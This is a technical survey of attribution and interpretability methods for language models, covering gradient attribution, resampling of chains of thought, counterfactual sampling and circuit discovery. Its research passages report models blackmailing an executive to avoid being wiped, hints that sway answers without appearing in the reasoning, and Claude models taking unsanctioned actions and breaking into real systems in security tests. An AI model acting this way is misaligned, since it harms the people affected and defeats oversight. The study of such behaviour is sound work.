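Nguyen measured these effects on 120 factual questions from Natural Questions Open, a public dataset. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answered each question in at most 16 tokens, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to divide the logit of each generated token among earlier tokens. Ignoring signs, when all earlier tokens were eligible, the tokens the model had already written received 29% of the attribution, the question received 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question) received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that structure a chat, especially the one that opens the text, which tends to receive a large share although it carries no content.

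Fixing the prefix also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without a fixed prefix had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, about three of their top five tokens. The order can change because Integrated Gradients fades in an eligible prefix together with the prompt, so it measures much of the prompt's influence while the prefix is only partly present. A fixed prefix is fully present from the start.

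The choice of score had an effect of the same size. Let $z_k$ be the logit of the token the model wrote and $p_k$ its probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\,\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

A prompt word that raises every token's logit equally gets a positive attribution for the logit but zero for the log-probability, because it doesn't change any token's probability. In the experiment, the rankings for the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those for the log-probability and 0.62 with those for the probability.

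Agreement was lowest, at 0.47, between the probability and the log-probability, even though one always rises when the other does. At any single point their gradients differ only by the factor $p_k$, which is the same for every prompt word and so can't change the ranking. But $p_k$ changes as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input. The probability therefore gives more weight to the part of the path where the token is already likely, while the log-probability also counts large relative changes where the token is still very unlikely.

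Conditioning can apply to the model's internal decisions as well as to its words. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. When the router switches experts, the output can jump, and gradients don't capture jumps. If the output went from 0 to 1 in a single jump and was flat elsewhere, the Integrated Gradients scores would add up to 0 instead of 1. On 60 of the questions, Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output, as a percentage of that change. More steps should shrink this gap steadily. With the router free to choose again at every step along the path, the median gap was 56% for 20 steps, 121% for 50 and 47% for 200. With the choice of experts fixed, it fell from 37% for 50 steps to 17% for 200. The gap also generally shrank with more steps in Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion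 model whose order of filling in blanks stays fixed during the calculation, but this is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

These figures all come from one attribution method and, apart from the diffusion result, mainly from one small model that gave very short answers. They show that the choices can matter a great deal, but the 29% is not an estimate for language models in general. In a long answer, the prefix has many more tokens that can receive credit.

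### Deletion and insertion tests

According to Nguyen, a test of an attribution's faithfulness should change only the eligible features and measure the score named in the contract.

The deletion test, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for MExGen, removes the highest-ranked features first and measures the score after each removal. Suppose only one word of a three-word prompt matters. If the method ranks that word first, the probability of the output might go from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first removal and stay there, giving a mean of 0.3 over the four values. If the method ranks it last, the probability stays at 0.9 until the final removal, and the mean is 0.7. A lower mean, or a smaller area under the curve, is better because the curve shows the score rather than its fall. The insertion test starts with the features removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

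For OLMoE, with the prefix eligible, the Integrated Gradients ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Random rankings are easy to beat, but the result is useful because it held even though the scores often failed to add up to the correct total. The error in the sum correlated only weakly with performance on the two tests (−0.26 and −0.22), so rejecting the scores because of it would have meant discarding mostly useful rankings.

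### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

When the output is longer than one token, an analyst can remove part of the prompt and then either rescore the original answer, as the log-probability scalarizer does, or let the model write a new one.

In the translation, removing "dog" and rescoring leaves "noir" at 0.90, because "Le chien est" still precedes it in the model's input. If the model writes a new answer, it may produce "Il est noir" ("It is black"), and the analyst then needs a scalarizer that compares the two texts. Rescoring shows how much support the original words have lost, while generation shows what the model would have written instead. Nguyen holds that a contract about the original answer calls for rescoring, since a new answer belongs to a different contract. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that common measures of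 context attribution, such as the drop in log-probability after removing the top-ranked parts, also concern the original response.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method of this kind. The method runs the model twice with the same response, once on the real prompt and once on a copy in which a neutral token masks the words of interest. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked words. It needs only these two end points, whereas Integrated Gradients takes many small steps between them. At each operation inside the model, DeltaTrace uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. For $h = a^2$, with $a$ going from 1 to 3, that ratio is (9 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 4, whereas the gradient at 3 is 6. Multiplying the ratio by the input change of 2 gives the true output change of 8, while the gradient would give 12. The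 scores therefore add up exactly to the difference in log-probability.

A rescoring method can't show where the model would have gone wrong on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) gives an example from research on editing single facts stored in a model. Researchers had often tested such edits by feeding in the correct answer token by token, so one wrong token could not lead to another. When the models had to write the answers themselves, every editing method did worse.

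*LIFT* (2025) combines the two procedures. It replaces one step in a model's reasoning, has the model regenerate the remaining steps, and measures the probability of the original final answer given the new reasoning. This takes more compute than rescoring because the model has to generate text for every step tested. The result also varies with the text the model samples.

### Tracing influence through the generated text

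Fixing the prefix is least satisfactory when a model reasons at length before it answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several items scattered through a long text. When they applied an existing attribution method to the final answer, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. They also ranked the prompt tokens by attribution, and the share of tokens known to be necessary that appeared in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. This ranking excluded the reasoning tokens, so the drop shows that the method became worse at identifying which parts of the prompt mattered.

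A more sensitive method for single tokens doesn't solve this problem. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that methods from the era of classifiers rely too heavily on first-order gradients, which can be zero where a larger change to the input would still matter. Their score for the influence of token $i$ on a target token $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i \to T) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

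Here $M_i$ measures how much information flows from token $i$ to the target through the model's attention layers, $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes, and $I_i$ measures how far the predicted distribution shifts when the analyst masks the token. The analyst chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Curvature helps with a function like $x^2$ at zero, where the gradient vanishes but the second derivative is 2. Where the function is completely flat, the second derivative is also zero, and only the masking term can detect an influence.

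HETA beat nine other methods on 2,000 passages in which one half contained the answer to a question and the other half was a distraction. The size of its advantage is hard to interpret because the published measure subtracts the share of credit on the distraction from the share on the relevant half, so it can't exceed 1, but the reported averages reach 5.10. The test also used only the first token of each answer, before the model had generated any other words, so the result doesn't show how well HETA separates the prompt's influence from that of the model's own earlier words.

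CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, keeps the credit that goes to generated tokens and passes it back to whatever produced them. It first applies any ordinary attribution method to every generated token, with all earlier tokens eligible. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the credit for each token adds up to 1. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s credit that goes to token $j$, the total influence over all direct and indirect routes is

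$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text. Suppose the credit for "noir" goes 0.5 to "chien", 0.4 to "black" and 0.1 to "dog", and the credit for "chien" goes 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "black". "Black" then has four times the direct influence of "dog" on "noir". CAGE adds the influence that passes through "chien", which gives "dog" 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and "black" 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

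One weakness of CAGE is that it adds different kinds of influence together as if they were the same. In this example, "dog" determined that the adjective is masculine, while "black" determined the colour. CAGE also drops all evidence against a word, because Walker and Ewetz found that negative scores made the calculation unstable. They describe CAGE as a simplified model of how influence spreads rather than a direct account of the computation.

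CAGE nevertheless did better than direct attribution in the tests. In one maths problem, direct attribution for the final answer missed two of the prompt sentences needed to solve it, while CAGE found them all. Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and ran deletion tests on four models and three datasets. CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average, though some of the gains were tiny. When the model's whole output is a single token or sentence, there is no earlier generated text to trace through, so CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution.

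Pan and colleagues trace influence in a similar way but much faster. Their method, FlashTrace, attributes the answer to the earlier text, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for another pass, which moves credit back towards the prompt. DeltaTrace avoids the tracing step by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. In deletion tests on Qwen3-8B, it did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including maths, where the area was 0.23 for DeltaTrace and 0.35 for FlashTrace. These tests suit DeltaTrace well because they measure the probability of the whole response, which is the quantity it divides up. However, because DeltaTrace explains the whole response, it also credits prompt words that affect only a digression in the reasoning and not the answer.

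The number of routes a method follows can greatly change its results. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasons about a picture of an officer. The officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence. It ranked 51st when only the strongest route through the reasoning was followed, and 2nd when all routes were added up, because many words in the reasoning each carried a little of the cap's influence.

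### When a fixed prefix hides the prompt's influence

If the prompt had been "The cow is black" instead of "The dog is black", the model would have written "La vache est noire", with a feminine adjective. The masculine "noir" is therefore due to the word "dog". But when "Le chien est" is held fixed, "dog" gets a score of zero, because "chien" already determines the gender. Holding the model's earlier words fixed hides any influence the prompt had through them.

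Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how large this hidden part can be. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote for each. If $p$ is the probability of the suggested answer, the two effects of the hint, averaged over questions, are

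$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The first adds the hint but keeps the reasoning written without it. The second omits the hint but uses the reasoning that the hint led to. Suppose the probabilities for one question are as follows.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
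| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The hint raises the probability of the suggested answer from 0.10 to 0.80. When an analyst removes the hint from the prompt but keeps the model's reasoning fixed, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The hint therefore gets a score of 0.20, although its full effect is 0.70, because the score leaves out the indirect effect of 0.50 through the reasoning.

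With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets. Its size relative to the direct effect varied with the model, the dataset and the form of the hint. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on two of the datasets, while for Gemma 3 4B, the direct effect was larger on two. When the prompt's metadata stated the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger. When black squares marked both the correct options in the worked examples and the suggested option, most of the hint's influence came through the reasoning. Keeping the prefix fixed would therefore have hidden more of this subtler hint's effect.

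An auditor who wants to know whether a hint changed the answer has to let the reasoning change too. A fixed prefix is still right for narrower questions, such as why the model drew a particular conclusion from the reasoning it had already written. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method designed for such questions. It removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and rescores everything that follows, to measure each sentence's influence on every later one. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences, because the model never has to write new text.

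## Explaining one sampled answer or the distribution of answers

Most chatbots sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. "One instance" can then mean the prompt, one answer to it, or all the answers the prompt could produce, and each of these needs a different explanation.

### Three meanings of "one instance"

Suppose the hospital's model reads one patient's notes 100 times. It recommends a chest scan in 60 answers and no scan in the other 40. The doctor saw one of those 40.

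If the instance is the prompt, the explanation identifies what in the notes affects how likely the model is to recommend a scan. The analyst changes the notes and measures the new share of sampled answers that recommend one. If removing the sentence about a cough lowers that share from 60% to 30%, the sentence raises the chance of a scan recommendation by 30 percentage points.

If the instance is the answer the doctor saw, we need to explain why the model advised against a scan this time. The notes can't fully explain that, because the model usually recommends a scan when given the same notes. The rest of the explanation is in the tokens the model happened to sample before it gave its advice. Perhaps this answer began by mentioning that the patient had a scan last month, which led the model to advise against another.

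If the instance is the full set of possible answers, the analyst asks what separates the A answers from the B answers. The notes are the same in every run, so the analyst looks for the points where the answers diverge.

Estimating the shares doesn't take many samples. The standard error of a proportion $p$ from $n$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 100 samples is at most 5 percentage points. For a comparison of two prompts with 100 samples each, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points. A fall from 60% to 30% is therefore clear evidence of an effect, but a fall from 60% to 55% could easily be due to chance.

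A single run can also give the wrong impression of a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. It did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a standard error of about 6 points), so someone who looked at only one run would probably not have seen these actions.

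### The case against a single chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain is an inadequate basis for claims about what caused the answer. A model computes the probabilities for one next token deterministically from the text so far, so a researcher can trace that computation. But a reasoning model samples every token of its chain, which makes its output nondeterministic, as Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about earlier work.

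Saying that a sentence in the chain caused the answer means that the answer would probably have been different without it. A single chain contains no information about what would have happened without that sentence.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model's chain of reasoning included a sentence about whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and a later one about whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, although the two sentences look equally important. The researchers also asked language models to identify the important steps in such chains by reading them. The best model's score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given measurement noise on one set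 of maths problems, and about a sixth on another.

### Resampling from each sentence

Resampling means generating many continuations from the same point. To test sentence $S_i$, Macar and colleagues keep the sentences before it, delete the rest and let the model continue 100 times. They exclude the continuations that begin with a sentence similar in meaning to $S_i$, and compare the outcomes of the others with the outcomes when $S_i$ is kept.

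Let $p_i(k)$ be the share of outcome $k$ with the sentence and $p'_i(k)$ its share with a different sentence instead. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'_i \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_k p'_i(k) \log \frac{p'_i(k)}{p_i(k)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. If the hospital's model recommends a scan in 60% of continuations with the sentence and 50% without it, the importance is 0.020. If the share without the sentence is 70% instead, the importance is 0.022. The score therefore measures how much the sentence shifts the distribution, but not which outcome it favours.

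Du and colleagues criticise the score for this reason. They add that it can rise when probability moves between answers nobody is interested in. It also becomes noisy when the model nearly always writes the same sentence at that point, because few continuations are different enough to use. They prefer a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is that chance after step $a$ is added. The sentence about point A has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. In maths solutions by a small model, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

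Rare effects are easy to confuse with chance. In a chain of 300 steps, testing each step separately at the usual 5% level would flag about 15 even if none had any effect. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps in the whole sequence of estimates.

A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model evaluates a long logical expression and works out one part of it in every continuation. The answer depends on that step, but the step doesn't change the probability of the answer, because the model would have written it anyway.

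The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in a 100-sentence chain requires 10,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Ideas that return after removal

A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, so a test that removes a sentence once can give a low score to an idea the model repeats often. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect. It attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the right answer from the other steps.

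Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience. They delete the sentence, let the model continue and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity is above a threshold, they count one round, delete the text from that sentence onward and try again. If the idea reappears twice but not a third time, its resilience is 2.

They also use a stricter importance score, counterfactual++, which has the same formula as before, except that $p'_i$ includes only continuations in which the idea never returns.

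### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a test scenario in which a model acts as Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair. Their chains of thought often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation look like the obvious motive.

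For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail. They resampled every sentence 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage or making a plan.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. In the hospital example, with its two outcomes and a 60% share, scores this low would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that stated a plan had a larger effect. The simpler importance score had differed little between the kinds of sentence.

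The evidence about planning is weaker than it looks. The counterfactual++ score for a sentence that plans blackmail uses only continuations in which no similar plan ever appears. Such continuations are less likely to end in blackmail partly because of how they were selected. This doesn't undermine the result for self-preservation, since this kind of selection would tend to increase the score.

Macar and colleagues call that result a null finding and don't treat it as proof that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. The method tests only the sentences a model writes, and its internal activations could represent a goal that it never writes down. The shutdown emails also stay in the prompt throughout the experiment, so the threat of being wiped may still have mattered even though writing "My primary goal is survival" did little to cause the blackmail.

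### Edited text and text the model would write

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence at that point. An on-policy edit uses a sentence the model produced there. They make one by resampling from the chosen point until the model writes something with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

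In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero. These sentences were handwritten, copied from another model or copied from a different chain by the same model. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the text right after the edit continued as if the edit had not been made in 11% of on-policy cases, compared with 25% to 28% for the three kinds of off-policy sentence.

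A weak effect from a handwritten sentence may therefore mean only that the sentence didn't fit. But this pattern doesn't hold in maths problems, where the text carried on unchanged after 32% of on-policy sentences and 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

### How a hint's influence builds up

Zaman and Srivastava showed that the effect of a hint can pass through a model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the reasoning this happens.

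One study gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. It used 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that chain, and sampled 100 continuations. It repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the chain.

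The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the model received more of the chain of thought, with no single decisive sentence. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an individual's undated replication, found that the study's data contained 38 distinct questions, some of them repeated. On 28 of these, the share of hinted answers in the original results rose from 30% with none of the chain to 99% with all of it. The replication also gave two smaller models both these chains and chains that had led to the right answer. The correct chains pulled the models towards their conclusion about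 as strongly as the biased ones. Much of the rise therefore reflects a general tendency to finish an argument already started, whether or not a hint lies behind it.

Other studies have found more sudden changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. They measured the answer's probability at the end of each step, whereas resampling lets the model continue reasoning and perhaps correct itself.

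It also matters whether the hint stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues kept it there when they tested a small reasoning model on 100 moral questions. Only 15% of the responses contained any step that clearly changed the odds of the final answer, compared with 58% without a hint. With the hint in the prompt, the answer was often settled before the reasoning began. In the transplant study, the hint was no longer in the prompt, so it could influence the answer only through the sentences it had helped to produce.

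### Sensitivity analysis for models that return only text

Resampling from the middle of a chain requires a model that can continue a given text, but many commercial services accept only a prompt. An analyst can still sample whole answers and measure how their distribution depends on each word of the prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a method for this called distribution-based sensitivity analysis.

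For each word, the method finds a few close alternatives. In the experiments, GPT-4 supplied synonyms, such as "charged" for "accused". The analyst samples a set of answers to the original prompt and another set with the word replaced, then uses an embedding model to turn every answer into a vector. With $n$ original answers $y_a$, $m$ new answers $y'_b$ and a distance $d$ between their vectors, the effect of the change is the energy distance:

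$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b).$$

The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the other two subtract the variation within each set. Suppose every answer is either A or B, with a distance of 1 between them, and the new word lowers the share of A from 60% to 40%. Two random answers from different sets then differ with probability 0.52, and two from the same set differ with probability 0.48. The energy distance is 2 × 0.52 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.08.

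The analyst judges whether this could be chance by mixing the two sets, splitting them at random and recomputing the distance, several hundred times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. The method averages the results over a word's alternatives. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a general version that tests any change to the prompt.

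Because the alternatives are synonyms, the method measures sensitivity to wording. If a model responds the same way to "breathlessness" and "shortness of breath", the word gets a low score, even if the symptom determined the diagnosis. To test whether the symptom matters, the analyst would have to remove it or replace it with a different one.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with legal and clinical prompts but don't test it on cases where the influential words are known. In the clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they interpret as a sign of stability. It could also mean they took too few samples to detect an effect. The word rankings of seven models had rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. They attribute this low agreement to differences between the models, but if most words have little effect, sampling noise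 could also lower the correlations.

The method is also expensive. A prompt of 50 words with three alternatives each and 40 answers per version requires about 6,000 answers.

### Removing the randomness

An analyst could avoid sampling by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has a single answer, so "one instance" is no longer ambiguous. This is the right approach if the deployed system also uses greedy decoding. If the deployed system samples, as is recommended for Qwen3's reasoning mode, the analyst is explaining a different way of running the model.

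In the hospital example, if a single token decides between the two outcomes, greedy decoding always recommends the scan. The analysis then misses the 40% of answers that advise against it, although doctors would still see them. Greedy decoding also distorts the measured effect of changes to the prompt. An edit that lowers the chance of recommending a scan from 90% to 60% has no visible effect, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% reverses the answer.

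### Explaining the answer that caused harm

A patient who missed a necessary scan because of a model's answer wants to know why the model gave that answer, and may not care what 99 other runs would have produced. But those runs can show whether the answer was a rare accident or something the hospital should have expected, and what would have made it less likely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses resampling in this way to investigate security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they had no internet access. One model stopped its attack when it realized that the systems were real. When Anthropic resampled from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In another incident, adding clues that the attack was unauthorized made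 Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous.

Changed odds still don't settle whether this particular answer would have been different. To answer that, an analyst can hold the randomness fixed. One way to sample a token is to add a random number $u_v$ to the logit $\ell_v$ of every token $v$ and pick the highest total:

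$$y = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + u_v).$$

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly its usual probability. The analyst can then change the prompt, reuse the same random numbers and see whether the answer changes. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable numbers from a text when nobody recorded the originals, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing.

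Suppose one token decides whether a patient gets a scan, and a clearer description of the cough would have raised the chance of a scan from 60% to 80%. The model originally chose "no scan" whenever that token's random number exceeded the other's by more than log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. With the clearer description, the difference would have to exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which happens 20% of the time. Half of the patients who were refused a scan would therefore have got one, and nobody would have lost one. This is an example of what *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability, meaning that the original token stays unless its odds fall relative to another token's.

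The figure of one half depends on how the system uses its random numbers. If it drew new ones for the clearer notes, 80% of those patients would have got a scan. Both assumptions give the same overall shares of 80% and 20%, so the analyst cannot tell from the answers which one is right and has to know how the system samples.

Reusing random numbers token by token can also go wrong when the same token means something different in the new context. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a game in which a model picks option 2, to hide from a bear. In a new scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. The token-level method makes option 2 more likely, although the first choice was cautious. Their method carries over the meaning of the choice, such as caution or courage, instead of the token. It needs only sampled answers. The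 analyst can define the categories of meaning or have another language model find them, but categories that are too broad can leave out what was particular to the case.

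## Whether one task means one mechanism

Resampling can show which sentences change a model's answer, but not which parts of the model compute it. To find those parts, researchers look for circuits, usually one per task. Using one circuit per task assumes that the model computes the answer the same way for every example. Several studies from 2026 test that assumption, and their results at first seem to conflict.

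### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit study starts with pairs of prompts. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for example, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) pair "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", with a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". A metric $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer to the first prompt, for instance the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

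The components are usually the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Connections carry the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. To measure how much one connection matters, a researcher can run the model on the clean prompt, give that connection the value it has on the corrupted prompt, and record the change in $m$. Testing every connection this way requires a separate run for each one, so most large studies estimate the change from gradients.

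EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to connections. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the score on example $x$ is

$$s(e; x) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\bigr).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of those prompts, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. Five steps ($K = 5$) are usually enough.

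The researcher then averages each connection's scores over all the examples and keeps the connections with the largest averages. This replaces each example's list of scores with a single list, so the researcher can't tell from it whether the model used the same connections for all the examples or different ones for different groups of examples.

To test the circuit's faithfulness, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts but gives every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value. If $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection corrupted, the score is

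$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything corrupted and 3 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's, and it can also fall below 0. Averaging over examples can hide the use of different mechanisms, and a high score doesn't reveal it, because a circuit that contains two mechanisms can do well on the examples of both.

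### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues created this situation on purpose, using four simple tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". In entity binding, it reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. The other two tasks were addition and completing a repeated sequence. For each pair, they searched for one circuit on each task alone and one on an equal mixture of the two. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

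The table shows the faithfulness of three of these circuits in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits are nearly useless for each other's task, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

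The two tasks don't have to make up equal shares of the examples. In GPT-2, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task. Once indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the examples, the circuit reached 88% of the score of one found for that task. But with an older and cruder way of scoring connections, mixing didn't occur in two of nine pairs. In one of them, the mixed circuit in effect covered only one task, scoring 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

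### Variants of a single task

Nobody would normally treat a mix of addition and entity binding as one task, so the more practical question is whether the same thing happens inside an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in the sentence or the position of the box in question, or by replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others that differed from it in the same respect.

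They counted a transfer from variant $i$ to variant $j$ as a failure if the circuit from $i$ scored worse on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit by more than the score would typically vary with a different sample of test prompts (a median of 5.6 percentage points). Across three models, this gave 136 pairs.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
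| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Circuit size can't explain the asymmetry because all the circuits were the same size. However, the test's margin for chance accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the search, which might have picked different connections on another run.

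### Sorting the examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the examples before averaging. For each example, their method finds the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution and records only which connections are in that set. It compresses these records to 20 numbers per example, clusters examples with similar numbers without using task labels, and runs the usual circuit search on each cluster.

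On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed the indirect-object task with sequence completion, the method produced seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task. Circuits from these clusters worked on their own task and almost never on the other. Circuits from random groups of examples worked about equally well on both tasks.

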